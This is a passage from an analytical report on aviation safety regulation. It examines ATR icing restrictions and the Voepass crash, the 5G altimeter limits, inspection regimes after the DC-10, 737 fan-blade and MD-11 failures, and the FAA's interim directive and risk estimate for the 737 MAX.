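On 11 January 1995 the FAA let ATRs fly in ordinary icing again, provided that airlines trained their crews and set up a system for forecasting freezing rain and drizzle. On the ATR 72, airlines also had to remove a lock that stopped pilots from extending the flaps at high speed in an emergency. Crews could no longer use flaps while circling. On 1 June the full ban was due to return for any aircraft without an approved modification. The FAA wanted the aircraft modified because it had come to think that operating limits "may not have the desired long term effect".

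### Larger boots and a weaker rule

ATR's modification was a larger boot, which nearly doubled the protected area, according to Lopez. Airlines fitted it to nearly 175 US aircraft, Aviation Week's *Federal Aviation Administration* reported. In a proposal that October, the FAA said the boots alone would not make the aircraft safe enough and crews would still need special procedures. Yet each successive order allowed ATRs into more kinds of weather.

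| In force from | Ordinary icing | Freezing rain or drizzle in the forecast | Freezing rain or drizzle reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 December 1994 | Barred if forecast or reported | Barred | Barred |
| 11 January 1995 | Allowed after training and other steps | Barred | Barred |
| 26 May 1995 | Allowed with larger boots | Allowed | Barred |
| 11 June 1996 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, but crews must leave once ice covers much of a side window |

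The last row comes from the permanent rule, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Aerospatiale Model ATR-42 and ATR-72 Series Airplanes* (1996). The FAA issued it together with similar rules for 17 other groups of turboprops that had rubber boots and unpowered ailerons. Several manufacturers objected that their aircraft had flown millions of hours without an icing upset. The FAA answered that no aircraft, whatever its record, had been certified for these large drops.

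Airlines had read the proposed rule as a ban on flying into forecast freezing rain or drizzle. One calculated that such a ban would have forced it to cancel nearly 75% of its flights in January 1996. The FAA replied that it had never intended a ban and rewrote the text to make this clear. The final rule requires crews to ask controllers for priority to change route or altitude based on what they see on the window, but doesn't require them to act on reports from forecasters or weather observers.

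The new rule relies on ice on the window instead of a forecast. A forecast can keep an aircraft out of the danger altogether, but it may miss the danger or raise a false alarm that cancels flights. Ice on the window is a more reliable warning, but it appears only when the aircraft is already in the danger. The rule therefore works only if the pilots look for the ice, recognise it and get out within minutes.

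The permanent rule therefore restricted weather much less than the ban had. But the aircraft had also changed. Larger boots left less room for a ridge of ice, and the restriction on flaps removed the condition that had let one form so far back. CENIPA, Brazil's accident investigator, reviewed earlier ATR icing accidents in July 2026 and listed no aileron reversal after Roselawn. The replacement seems to have been enough for the fault that prompted the ban, but ATRs have continued to crash in ice in other ways.

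### ATR icing accidents after 1996

Heavy ice can bring down an aircraft even when it doesn't affect the ailerons. It adds drag, which slows the aircraft, and raises the speed at which the wing stalls, or abruptly loses much of its lift. An ATR 42 crashed in Italy in 1987 after collecting severe ice, killing 37 people. In December 2002 a TransAsia cargo ATR 72 stalled in severe icing and fell into the sea off Taiwan, with no survivors. In January 2009 an Empire Airlines ATR 42 stalled just short of the runway at Lubbock, Texas, and both pilots survived with serious injuries. In November 2010 an Aero Caribbean ATR 72 crashed in Cuba after flying into severe icing, killing all 68 people aboard.

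The French authority reviewed such events in 2005 and found that some crews had stayed in severe icing because they did not recognise it, while others had recognised it and deliberately carried on. In every case it examined, following the procedure would have kept the flight safe and required no unusual skill. It concluded that the ATR had no inherent unsafe condition as long as pilots obeyed the rules. That conclusion is hard to accept as it stands, because the same review showed that pilots sometimes did not obey them.

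Authorities kept adding to the rules. In 1999, after incidents and an accident in which crews had not switched on the de-icing boots, the FAA proposed an order on when to use them. It later found that the minimum speeds for severe icing left too little margin if a crew banked steeply while escaping, so it issued another order. In 2009 EASA required every ATR to have a performance monitor, which compares the aircraft's actual drag and speed with those expected of an ice-free aircraft and alerts the crew when ice is probably slowing it down, so that pilots no longer had to judge the ice by eye alone.

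### Voepass Flight 2283

On 9 August 2024, an ATR 72 operated by the Brazilian airline Voepass stalled at 17,000 feet, entered a flat spin and crashed in Vinhedo, near São Paulo, killing all 62 people aboard. Forecasters had warned of severe icing between 12,000 and 21,000 feet along the route. CENIPA, Brazil's air accident investigation agency, published its final report on 23 July 2026.

The aircraft was subject to a restriction much like the 1994 ban. Part of the boot system on its right wing had failed, and the airline's minimum equipment list, which sets out what may be broken on departure and under what conditions, allowed flight with failed boots only outside known or forecast icing. Another crew had noticed the fault the night before and mentioned it to mechanics, but nobody wrote it in the aircraft's log, so nothing prompted the airline to apply the restriction. CENIPA found that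 the airline's pilots often left faults out of the log because they worried that the aircraft would be out of service for a long time.

The pilots knew about the fault, and the captain mentioned it about an hour before the crash. The co-pilot pointed out that the fault was not in the log and that they would have to fly at 11,000 feet to avoid ice. This was sound advice, because the air was above freezing up to about 12,000 feet. The captain did not answer, and a few minutes later the crew accepted a clearance to 17,000 feet.

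The performance monitor gave its mildest advisory eight times during the flight. A stronger alert came 1 minute 42 seconds before the stall warning, and the most urgent one came 13 seconds before it. CENIPA found no sign that the pilots had registered any of them. At least one of these alerts had sounded on 10.9% of the 15,365 Voepass flights CENIPA examined, a higher rate than at other airlines, and crews had grown used to them. Near the end, a controller told the crew to stay at 17,000 feet because of other traffic. The crew never asked for an immediate descent or declared an emergency.

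A second restriction also failed on this flight. One windscreen wiper was out of order, and the airline did log that fault. The equipment list therefore barred departure if rain was forecast around the time of take-off or landing. Rain was forecast, but Voepass dispatched the aircraft anyway, so better record-keeping might not have saved the flight.

The 1994 ban might not have prevented the crash. It applied to every ATR whether or not the boots worked, so it would not have depended on a log entry. A competent dispatcher would have had to cancel the flight or plan it at a lower altitude, but the evidence of the wiper makes it doubtful that Voepass would have done so. The ban would also have been highly disruptive. Forecasters issued 25 severe icing warnings covering São Paulo state that August, and a ban on all forecast icing would have applied even more often.

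CENIPA asked EASA to consider with ATR whether to make the most urgent alert a full warning, and whether the procedure for the next most urgent alert should require immediate action. EASA had already certified new monitoring software. CENIPA also asked Brazil's regulator to reconsider a January 2026 rule change that made pilots, instead of dispatchers, responsible for finding new weather information during a flight. ATR (2026) responded that the accident showed the importance of maintenance, procedures and training. Internazionale's *Brazil report cites icing, pilot actions, safety culture in deadly Voepass crash* (2026) also stressed the airline's failings. Those failings were serious, but nearly two decades earlier the French authority had described crews who stayed in severe ice.

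Other types covered by the 1996 rules have had similar accidents. The NTSB's *Bering Air Crash Attributed to Excess Aircraft Weight and Improper Airspeed Management* (2026) concerns a Cessna Caravan that crashed in severe icing off Alaska in February 2025, killing all ten people aboard. The plane was also over its maximum weight.

### 5G signals and radio altimeters

A radio altimeter measures an aircraft's height by bouncing a signal off the ground. Pilots need it to land in thick fog, and automatic systems use it to determine when to reduce thrust or prepare the brakes. A false reading can cause a fatal crash. In 2009 a faulty altimeter on a Turkish Airlines 737 led the autothrottle to cut the power on approach to Amsterdam, and nine people died. Outside interference played no part in that failure.

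These altimeters use frequencies between 4.2 and 4.4 gigahertz. Mobile phone companies in the United States had bought the right to run 5G services between 3.7 and 3.98 gigahertz, and some older altimeters could not fully reject strong signals that close to their own band. The phone industry argued that dozens of countries already had similar services without confirmed interference. The FAA replied that transmitters elsewhere were often weaker or further from runways.

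On 7 December 2021, before the new service began, the FAA issued one AD for aeroplanes and another for helicopters. The aeroplane AD barred automatic landings and several kinds of low-visibility approach wherever an official notice warned of 5G interference. The notices listed the airports, so the FAA could add or remove one without rewriting the AD.

Some types needed further limits. In January 2022 the FAA found that interference could stop a Boeing 787's engines and braking systems from switching to landing mode, which might cause the aircraft to run off a slippery runway. The FAA barred 787s from landing on wet or snowy runways at the listed airports, even in clear air.

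The FAA then gradually removed the limits. It tested which altimeters could tolerate the signals at which airports and approved the safe combinations as alternative methods of compliance. When the service started on 19 January, AT&T and Verizon left transmitters near some runways switched off. Several foreign airlines still cancelled flights that day, partly because of doubts about the 777. By the end of the month, the FAA had cleared about 90% of the US airline fleet for most low-visibility landings at the affected airports.

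A permanent remedy took two more years. The phone companies extended their voluntary limits to July 2023 while airlines fitted filters or new altimeters. From that month the FAA barred aircraft with unprotected altimeters from these landings throughout the contiguous United States, and from February 2024 it required airliners to have altimeters that could tolerate the signals. The list of airports where crews could not make such landings became a list of those where protected aircraft could.

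No accident has been traced to 5G interference with an altimeter. The FAA received more than 400 reports of odd readings near 5G transmitters in the first year or so and attributed most of them to other causes. It could not rule out 5G in about 100 cases, which usually involved a false cockpit warning. The absence of accidents therefore does not show how much danger the limits averted. The phone companies' restraint and the new filters also make it hard to credit the landing limits alone.

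The problem is likely to return, because a US law of July 2025 ordered the sale of more spectrum between 3.98 and 4.2 gigahertz. That November, the communications regulator made a proposal that could shrink the gap below the altimeters' band from 220 megahertz to about 40. In January 2026 the FAA proposed requiring a new generation of altimeters before the new services start, which would reduce the need for another list of airports.

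### What makes such a limit enforceable?

A wrong forecast is more dangerous when the restriction covers weather in flight than when it covers landings at certain airports. If fog closes in on a listed airport, the crew can avoid the forbidden landing by diverting, which takes extra fuel and time. If the aircraft meets freezing drizzle that wasn't forecast, it is in danger even though the crew followed the rules. The limits on flying Robinson helicopters in strong wind or turbulence have the same weakness.

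Compliance with the 5G limits was also easy for other people to check. A dispatcher could compare the list with the destination before departure, and an inspector could later compare the landing with the weather at the time. It is much harder to tell from the ground whether a crew left severe icing promptly. ATR's performance monitor helps because it stores its alerts. But Voepass had that kind of data for thousands of flights, and CENIPA found no evidence that the airline had acted on it systematically.

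Crews can stay away from the airports on a list, but the restriction works only if the list includes the right ones. In 2022, that depended on phone companies telling the FAA where their transmitters were and how strongly they would broadcast. No one controls the weather, so no one can give the FAA equivalent information about ice. An authority that lets aircraft fly where ice may form has to assume that some will enter it, so the aircraft must be able to survive long enough for an ordinary crew to notice and leave.

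## When can added inspections stand in for a grounding?

Metal seldom breaks as soon as it cracks, so a mechanic usually has much longer to find a fatigue crack than the minutes an ATR crew has to notice ice and fly out of freezing drizzle. An authority can use that time by ordering airlines to examine the suspect part at set intervals and repair any aircraft with a crack, while letting them keep flying the rest. Because inspections don't slow the crack, they work only if somebody finds it before the part breaks.

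### How often is often enough?

A fatigue crack starts too small for any instrument to detect. It grows a little with each flight until a mechanic could find it, and then reaches a critical length at which the part can no longer carry its load. The interval between inspections has to be shorter than the time the crack takes to grow from detectable to critical length. Engineers often set it at half that time or less, so that a mechanic who misses the crack once gets another chance to find it.

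Suppose a crack takes 9,000 flights to grow from detectable to critical, and each inspection has an 80% chance of finding it. One inspection in that time misses 20% of cracks. If a second finds 80% of the remaining cracks, 4% go undetected.

| Inspection every | Looks before the part breaks | Cracks that nobody finds in time |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 flights | One or none | 40% |
| 9,000 flights | One | 20% |
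| 4,500 flights | Two | 4% |
| 3,000 flights | Three | 0.8% |

In the first row, a quarter of the cracks become detectable just after one inspection and break the part before the next.

The 4% depends heavily on the estimate of growth time. If cracks really take 3,000 flights to become critical, a third of them will do so between inspections 4,500 flights apart, and the share that nobody finds rises to 47%.

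It also depends on the two inspections being independent, which they often are not. Suppose one crack in ten is somewhere the instrument cannot reach. The average chance of detection could still be 80% per inspection, but a second inspection would leave 11% of cracks undetected, and further inspections could never bring that below 10%. People can also repeat a mistake. In February 2018 a fan blade broke on a United Airlines 777 approaching Honolulu. Pratt & Whitney had examined that blade with a heat-imaging method in 2010 and 2015, and the images from both years showed a mark where the crack was growing, which an inspector had attributed to the paint.

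If engineers set the deadline for the first inspection too late, a part can crack and break before the schedule even begins.

### The "not detected" factor

In TARAM, added inspections lower the "not detected" (ND) factor, the chance that nobody notices the damage in time. ND is technically another conditional probability, but the FAA lists it separately because it matters so much for cracks.

Suppose engineers expect two aircraft in a fleet to develop a serious crack before airlines can fit a stronger part. An undetected crack has a one in ten chance of causing a crash, which would kill 70% of the 150 people aboard. With one inspection before the part is fitted, the chance of missing the crack (ND) is 0.2 and the expected toll is 4.2 deaths, above the FAA's usual guideline of three. A second, independent inspection lowers ND to 0.04 and the expected toll to 0.84, which could be enough to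 keep the fleet flying.

The FAA wants analysts' ND estimates to account for chance finds as well as planned inspections, since a mechanic who opens a panel for some other reason may see the crack. It advises analysts to consult the manufacturer's damage tolerance analysis, which estimates how fast cracks grow and how much damage the structure can survive. The FAA's expectation that ND will be low for structural cracks fits past experience, but it can mislead when a part is buried inside a joint or when the damage tolerance analysis is wrong, and both were true of the MD-11.

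### A window in the DC-10's cargo door

In 1972, McDonnell Douglas relied on an inspection before every flight to make up for a weak lock on the DC-10, its new three-engine airliner.

The DC-10's rear cargo door opened outwards, so cabin pressure pushed against its latches. A ground handler closed the latches electrically and then pulled down a handle, which was meant to move only if the latches were fully shut. But the linkage was flexible enough for a handler to force the handle down even when they were not. On 12 June 1972 the door blew off an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. Air rushed out of the hold, and the cabin floor above it partly collapsed onto the control cables. The pilots kept enough control to land at Detroit, and nobody died.

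The NTSB recommended changing the lock so that the handle could not close while the latches were open, and adding vents so that a sudden loss of pressure would not collapse the floor. FAA staff in California began preparing an AD. But the agency's head, John Shaffer, agreed with the president of the company's Douglas division that the division would handle the matter through voluntary service bulletins instead. One bulletin called for a small window so that someone on the ground could check the locking pins. Another called for a support plate to stiffen the linkage.

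On 3 March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost the same door shortly after leaving Paris. This time the crew lost control when the floor collapsed, and all 346 people aboard died. The door had the window, but nobody looked through it before departure, and the handler who closed the door had not been trained to look. The support plate was missing, although factory records showed that inspectors had signed for it before delivery. The FAA then made the door changes mandatory.

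The FAA should have issued an AD instead of relying on a gentlemen's agreement, because the failure had already nearly destroyed an aircraft. But an AD might not have saved this one, since anyone checking the records for compliance would have found the work marked as complete. Critics usually focus on the agreement, but a stronger criticism is that the FAA relied on a person looking through a window each time to catch a fault that could open the door on any flight.

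### The DC-10's engine pylon

On 25 May 1979 an American Airlines DC-10 lost its left engine during take-off from Chicago, along with the pylon that held the engine to the wing. The aircraft rolled over and crashed, killing all 271 people aboard and two on the ground.

Investigators found near the runway a broken bolt from the engine mount, and on 28 May the FAA ordered inspections that focused on such bolts. But the bolt had broken as a result of the accident. The next day, after mechanics found other damage in another airline's DC-10, the FAA stopped US flights of the type until airlines had examined the pylon mounts more thoroughly. Most aircraft soon passed and returned to service.

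On 6 June the FAA learned of cracks in DC-10 pylons that had already passed inspection. It could not immediately tell whether mechanics had missed the cracks, which would mean the inspections were unreliable, or the cracks had formed since, which would mean the interval between inspections was far too long. Either explanation undermined the case for letting the aircraft fly. The FAA suspended the type certificate that day and restored it on 13 July.

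The damage came from a maintenance shortcut. American's mechanics removed the engine and pylon together with a forklift supporting them, and a small movement of the forklift could crack the pylon's rear mount. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that 274 DC-10s were grounded worldwide, and attributed their return to the finding that this procedure, rather than a fatal design flaw, had damaged the aircraft. The procedure had to stop, since repeated inspections alone would have been a poor remedy. A pylon could pass an inspection and crack the next time mechanics removed it.

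Jeff Guzzetti, a former FAA and NTSB investigator, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that American had been using the forklift to reach a bearing in the pylon that it needed to inspect. An inspection meant to make the aircraft safer had thus led to the damage that destroyed it. Guzzetti also said that McDonnell Douglas issued a bulletin in 1980 describing failures of the bearing's outer ring as a "safety of flight condition". The MD-11, which the company developed from the DC-10, has a similar bearing.

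### Fan blades on the 737

The CFM56-7B powers the generation of Boeing 737 that preceded the Max. On 27 August 2016 a fan blade broke in one of these engines on a Southwest Airlines 737 over the Gulf of Mexico. Debris punctured the fuselage and the cabin lost pressure, but the crew landed at Pensacola and no one was injured.

Regulators took a long time to make the response binding. The engine's manufacturer, CFM International, recommended ultrasonic inspections of certain blades in March 2017. The FAA proposed an AD that August and took public comments. EASA ordered inspections in March 2018 and gave airlines nine months to complete them. The FAA had still not finished its rule on 17 April 2018, when a blade broke on another Southwest 737. Debris broke a cabin window, and a passenger died after being partly pulled through the opening.

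Three days later the FAA issued an emergency AD. Airlines had 20 days to inspect the blades of engines with at least 30,000 flights, a group that included both failed engines. A further order extended the inspections to newer blades and required airlines to repeat them every 3,000 flights, an interval the FAA later cut to 1,600.

At six flights a day, a 737 makes 120 flights in 20 days. If cracks take thousands of flights to grow from detectable to critical, only a small share of cracked blades would break in that time. The deadline was therefore a reasonable way to inspect the oldest blades first without grounding hundreds of aircraft, but it did not protect anyone aboard an aircraft with a blade about to fail.

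A faster rule might not have prevented the death. The FAA's proposal also gave airlines months to comply, so the blade could still have been in service in April 2018. An earlier opportunity to find the crack came in 2012, when a workshop checked the blade using a dye that seeps into surface cracks and glows under ultraviolet light. The NTSB concluded that the crack was probably already there. The blade flew another 10,712 flights before it broke, without another inspection that could find a crack that small.

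The inspection interval for Pratt & Whitney's 777 engines was more clearly too long. After the Honolulu failure, the FAA ordered airlines to inspect the fan blades every 6,500 flights. In February 2021 a blade on another United 777 broke near Denver, only 2,979 flights after its last inspection. Nobody was hurt. The FAA then required airlines to inspect the blades before the next flight, which grounded the affected 777s.

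### The MD-11 after Louisville

On 4 November 2025, a UPS MD-11 taking off from Louisville, Kentucky, lost its left engine and pylon just after its nose lifted from the runway. It flew for 22 seconds, never rose above about 29 feet and crashed into an industrial area, killing the three pilots and 12 people on the ground. Aviation Week & Space Technology's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) gives the fullest account of the inspections that preceded the crash, drawing on the NTSB's May 2026 hearing.

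At the rear of the pylon, two metal eyes called lugs sit side by side around a steel ball bearing. The bearing's outer ring, or race, has a grease groove on the inside, and cracks started in that groove. NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* reported that fatigue cracking had spread across about 75% of the broken surface before the rest gave way. Once the race split, the load on the lugs changed. They began to crack as well, and both broke on the accident flight.

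Boeing, which had bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997, received its first report of a broken MD-11 race in 2002. In 2007 mechanics found a broken race and a cracked lug on an aircraft that had made only 6,058 flights. Boeing's safety board decided that this was "not a safety issue". Boeing predicted that a crack in a lug would hardly grow, and that if one lug failed, the other would hold the engine on. Mechanics also looked at the area every 30 months, which seemed often enough to find any damage in time.

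This ordinary inspection reasoning would have been sound if the engineering had been right. Boeing had in effect assumed that a detectable flaw would take an almost unlimited time to become critical. But the supposedly fail-safe lugs failed together, as Flying reported from the second day of the hearing.

The routine check was also poorly suited to the defect. In 2011 Boeing told airlines to look for a race that stuck out beyond the lugs. NTSB investigators explained that a race sticks out only after it has split all the way round and the halves have moved apart, so the check could not find a crack that was still growing. The bearing is deep inside the mount, and ABC News' *UPS never required inspection of part that failed before engine flew off* (2026) noted that problems are hard to spot without removing the engine. In testimony carried by ArcaMax, a UPS engineer said that normal inspections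 under either the airline's maintenance programme or Boeing's would not have led to the race being replaced, and that it "would have flown to failure."

Even this limited check was optional. Boeing described it in service letters, which manufacturers typically use for routine information, and did not mention the damage to the lugs. Boeing added the procedure to the maintenance manual but not to the approved schedule that would have required airlines to carry it out. UPS decided it did not need to change anything. The contractor that maintained the aircraft said UPS had asked its mechanics to look for corrosion, not for a failed bearing. Both companies pointed out to investigators that Boeing had called the existing inspections sufficient in the same letter that recommended changing them.

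A more thorough inspection, using instruments that can find cracks the eye would miss, was scheduled too late in the aircraft's life. The original schedule called for the first one at 19,900 flights. In 2014 Boeing asked the FAA to raise the figure to 29,260, nearly five times as many flights as the aircraft with the cracked lug had made in 2007, and the FAA agreed. The UPS aircraft had made about 21,000 flights when it crashed. According to WDRB, mechanics had last looked closely at the engine mount in October 2021, and the next detailed inspection was about 7,000 flights away. Under the original schedule, they would already have examined the lugs with instruments, though it is uncertain whether the lugs had cracked by then.

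The NTSB found ten other failures of this type of bearing. Airlines or repair firms had reported seven of them to Boeing and four to the FAA, but only two had been reported to both, and one to neither. When Boeing referred the 2007 case to the FAA, it left out the cracked lug. Boeing sends the FAA about 4,000 safety reports a year, of which 50 to 100 lead to ADs, so a report that plays down the danger can easily be overlooked.

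### Six months on the ground

The FAA grounded the MD-11 on 8 November, four days after the crash. A wider order on 14 November covered 167 US aircraft, according to the FAA. UPS examined its 26 MD-11s and found broken races on three. That is a high rate for a failure Boeing had considered harmless, and it supports the decision to ground the fleet first and work out an inspection afterwards.

In May 2026 the FAA approved a procedure for returning the MD-11 to service, and FedEx resumed MD-11 cargo flights on 10 May. As well as inspections, the procedure required airlines to replace the bearing before each aircraft could fly, Kulisch reported in *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service*. Airlines must then fit new bearings every 4,000 flights, according to NTD's *NTSB Hearing on UPS Cargo Crash Reveals Systemic Gaps in Aircraft Safety*. According to testimony at the hearing, the lugs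 must now be inspected every 450 flights, compared with every 2,900 when the MD-11 was certified.

Replacing the bearing on a schedule means mechanics don't have to find a crack in a place they can barely see. The 4,000-flight limit is also well below the 6,058 flights at which the 2007 aircraft already had a broken race and a cracked lug. The remedy still relies on inspecting the lugs, but those are easier to examine, and the engineers no longer assume that one lug will hold if the other breaks. According to STAT Times, Boeing staff acknowledged at the hearing that the company should have classed the bearing as a principal structural element, a part whose failure could destroy the aircraft.

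In April 2026 the office of Rep. McGarvey, a Kentucky congressman, published a letter urging the FAA to ground the MD-11 permanently, citing its structural deficiencies and declining use. UPS had already retired its MD-11s. FedEx had 29 when flights resumed, and on 1 December BNN Bloomberg's *FedEx orders 16 Boeing cargo jets ahead of MD-11 retirement* (2026) reported that the company still planned to retire them by 2032. As of July 2026, the NTSB's final report on the crash was expected in late 2026 or early 2027.

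### The A320's flight-control computer

Three weeks after the first MD-11 order, EASA stopped many more aircraft for a much shorter time. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark had suddenly pitched down without pilot command. At least 15 people were hurt, and the crew diverted to Tampa. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a computer that controls the elevators and ailerons if it ran a particular software version.

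On 28 November EASA issued an emergency AD requiring airlines to correct the computer before the next flight. It allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do the work. About 6,000 A320-family aircraft needed the correction. On most of them, a mechanic could reload the previous software in a few hours, but some older aircraft needed a different computer. By 1 December Airbus reported that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the work.

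Repeated inspections could not have replaced EASA's order. A vulnerable computer shows no fault until radiation corrupts its data, and the aircraft may pitch down seconds later, so a mechanic would find nothing at an earlier check. But airlines know which software each aircraft carries, so they could easily identify the vulnerable ones. Because a remedy also already existed, EASA could require airlines to correct the whole fleet at once. For the MD-11, the FAA had neither an inspection it could trust nor a ready supply of approved repairs, so a similarly worded order lasted six months.

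### Why inspections fail

The failures in these cases fall into a few groups, and several cases belong to more than one.

| What went wrong | Where it happened |
|---|---|
| Mechanics looked in the wrong place | DC-10 mount bolts in May 1979; the outside of the MD-11 bearing, while cracks grew inside |
| The inspection came too late or too seldom | 737 fan blades before 2018; 777 fan blades before 2021; the MD-11's detailed inspection |
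| Airlines could decline it | DC-10 cargo door; 737 fan blades in 2017; MD-11 bearing |
| Staff recorded work that they had not done | The missing plate on the Turkish DC-10's door |
| An inspector saw the sign and misread it | The 777 blade that broke near Honolulu |

Only two of these failures happened under a binding inspection order for the defect concerned. In 1979 the FAA discovered that its DC-10 inspections were inadequate before another aircraft crashed, and in 2021 the 777 landed safely at Denver. The fatal accidents in Paris, over Pennsylvania in 2018 and at Louisville all happened after a warning but before the FAA had required the relevant action. In most of these cases, somebody had underestimated the defect or been slow to act on it, so inspection under an AD was never properly tested.

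Famous accidents are a biased sample, however. When an inspection finds a crack, a mechanic replaces the part and hardly anyone hears about it.

### The inspections that nobody hears about

The FAA was issuing about 250 airworthiness directives (ADs) a year when the AD Compliance Review Team's *Airworthiness Directives Process Review Technical Report* (2009) examined the system. In a special audit the year before, inspectors had checked airlines' compliance with 5,628 ADs and found a rate of 98%. The team concluded that the system worked well and always had. Its members came from the FAA, Boeing, the airlines and consulting, so they had some interest in that conclusion. The audit measured whether airlines obeyed the directives, not whether the directives prevented accidents.

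The 2% can matter. The FAA ordered the audit after learning that Southwest had missed a structural inspection. The airline had flown 46 of its 737s on nearly 60,000 flights without required checks for fuselage cracks. When mechanics inspected the aircraft, they found cracks in six. None had led to an accident, which suggests that the inspection interval did include room for a missed check, but Southwest had used up that room without knowing it.

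Counting what inspections find gives better evidence. In 2019 Boeing learned that some 737s had cracks in their "pickle forks", fittings that help attach the wings to the fuselage. The FAA gave airlines seven days to inspect aircraft with at least 30,000 flights, and longer to inspect those with fewer. By 10 October airlines had examined 810 aircraft and found cracks in 38, nearly one in 20. They took those aircraft out of service for repair, and the others kept flying. Airlines that inspected Trent 1000 engines and 737 fan blades also removed cracked blades before they broke.

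These finds show that inspections can catch damage in time to repair it. How many crashes the repairs prevented is unclear, because some of the cracked parts would have lasted until retirement and mechanics would have found others by chance.

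## Why did instructions to pilots fail to contain the 737 MAX fault?

One faulty sensor could make a Boeing 737 MAX push its nose down repeatedly. In November 2018 the FAA kept the type in service by telling pilots to recognise when this was happening and switch off the motor responsible. Pilots would have only seconds to do this, whereas a mechanic looking for a cracked fan blade can shut down the engine, clean the part and spend an hour on it. Four months later, a crew switched off the motor but still crashed.

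### Software that relied on one sensor

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. If the angle became too high while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose.

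The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS could lower the nose of an aircraft in normal flight for up to ten seconds. The pilot could stop and reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot released them. Each time the pilot did not fully reverse the movement, the aircraft became harder to hold level.

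Hardly any pilots knew that MCAS existed. In 2016 the FAA approved Boeing's request to leave it out of the crew manual, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX took off from Jakarta with a faulty sensor. MCAS activated more than 20 times. The captain kept countering the software with the trim switches, then handed control to the co-pilot, whose corrections were too short. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people aboard.

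Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the night before. Helped by an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they cut power to the stabiliser motor and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. So when the FAA had to decide what to do, two crews were known to have faced the fault, and one had survived.

### What the November order required

Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November. The next day, the FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2018) required them to revise the flight manual within three days. If the stabiliser moved without a command and at least one of nine other signs appeared, pilots had to carry out the existing drill for a "runaway stabiliser". The signs included conflicting airspeed readings, a growing nose-down force and a stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall.

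The drill required pilots to control the nose with the column and electric trim, then move two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's motor. They had to leave the switches there until landing and trim with a hand-turned wheel beside their seats. The order added that pilots could use electric trim to relieve the force on the column before moving the switches.

The FAA called the order interim action. It put the cost at $85 for each of 45 US aircraft, or $3,825 in all.

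Most of the restrictions in earlier cases made the fault less likely to do harm before anyone had to react. The A220's thrust limit kept engines away from a damaging speed, and the 787's distance limit shortened the flight on one engine. The MAX order left the sensors, software and routes unchanged. In TARAM's formula, it could lower only the conditional probability that a sensor fault would end in a crash, and only by changing how pilots responded.

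The FAA's order also did not mention MCAS or the Lion Air crash, information that might have helped pilots. A draft had named MCAS, but an FAA manager had the reference removed. Stephen Dickson, who became head of the agency in 2019, later said officials thought an unfamiliar name might confuse crews, who needed to recognise a runaway stabiliser, not diagnose its cause.

MCAS did not behave like the runaway that pilots had practised, in which the stabiliser keeps moving. It stopped when they trimmed and returned a few seconds later, amid alarms that seemed to point to other problems. Pilots in a dive have no use for an explanation of the software, but they do need to recognise the failure. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the House committee that the order gave pilots a long list of signs that did little to identify it. The order also required no training.

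One of the nine signs, an alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, was inoperative on more than 80% of MAXs. Boeing had accidentally tied it to an optional display that most airlines had not bought. The company had known this since August 2017 and planned to correct it in 2020.

Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after many had asked for more information. On 27 November its representatives met American Airlines' pilots' union, whose members were angry that they had not known about the system. One Boeing official said the software fix would take "maybe six weeks-ish".

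### The estimate of 3 December

The FAA finished a TARAM analysis of the fault on 3 December. Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA predicted 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years, in an expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft, if nobody changed the design. The House committee put the predicted toll at more than 2,900 deaths, or about 190 per crash. The FAA had assumed that each crash would kill everyone aboard and some people on the ground.

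The committee's report gives the period as 30 years instead of 45. Both could be right if Boeing delivered the aircraft over 15 years and each one flew for 30.

The estimate of 15.4 accidents already included the expected benefit of the emergency airworthiness directive. The FAA assumed that 99 of every 100 crews would respond correctly. At the hearing recorded in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said crews would have to do so within ten seconds, amid a "cacophony" of alarms, and called the assumption tragically wrong.

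### How could officials read this as support for flying on?

The fifteen predicted crashes come from TARAM's calculation for the fleet's whole remaining life, which mainly shows whether a safety issue needs correcting. The MAX's result was about 800 times the FAA's guideline, so correction was plainly needed. The FAA had already decided that Boeing must change MCAS, and it expected the new software by July 2019. Whether the MAX could fly until then depended only on the risk during those months.

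That shorter-term risk looks small if the 99-in-100 assumption is right. As an illustration, not an FAA calculation, suppose each of the 4,800 aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year, as EASA assumes in its guidance. Then 15.4 crashes over 30 to 45 years is a rate of roughly 3 per 100 million flight hours. At that rate, a fleet of 300 aircraft, about the number flying that winter, would have one crash every 37 years. The House committee's figure of one crash every two years is for a fleet sixteen times as large.

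DeFazio also objected that the risk exceeded the certification limit of one catastrophe in a billion flight hours. The risk was about 30 times that limit, but the limit applies to new designs, not to aircraft awaiting a repair.

The review board in Seattle considered the analysis on 11 December and left the type in service. Dickson said the analysis was meant to help determine how quickly to require the repair (FlightGlobal, 2019). The FAA also said other TARAM results had supported the November order. Boeing said that its own analysis agreed with the FAA's conclusions and that the review board had considered the order and the bulletin sufficient until the software was ready.

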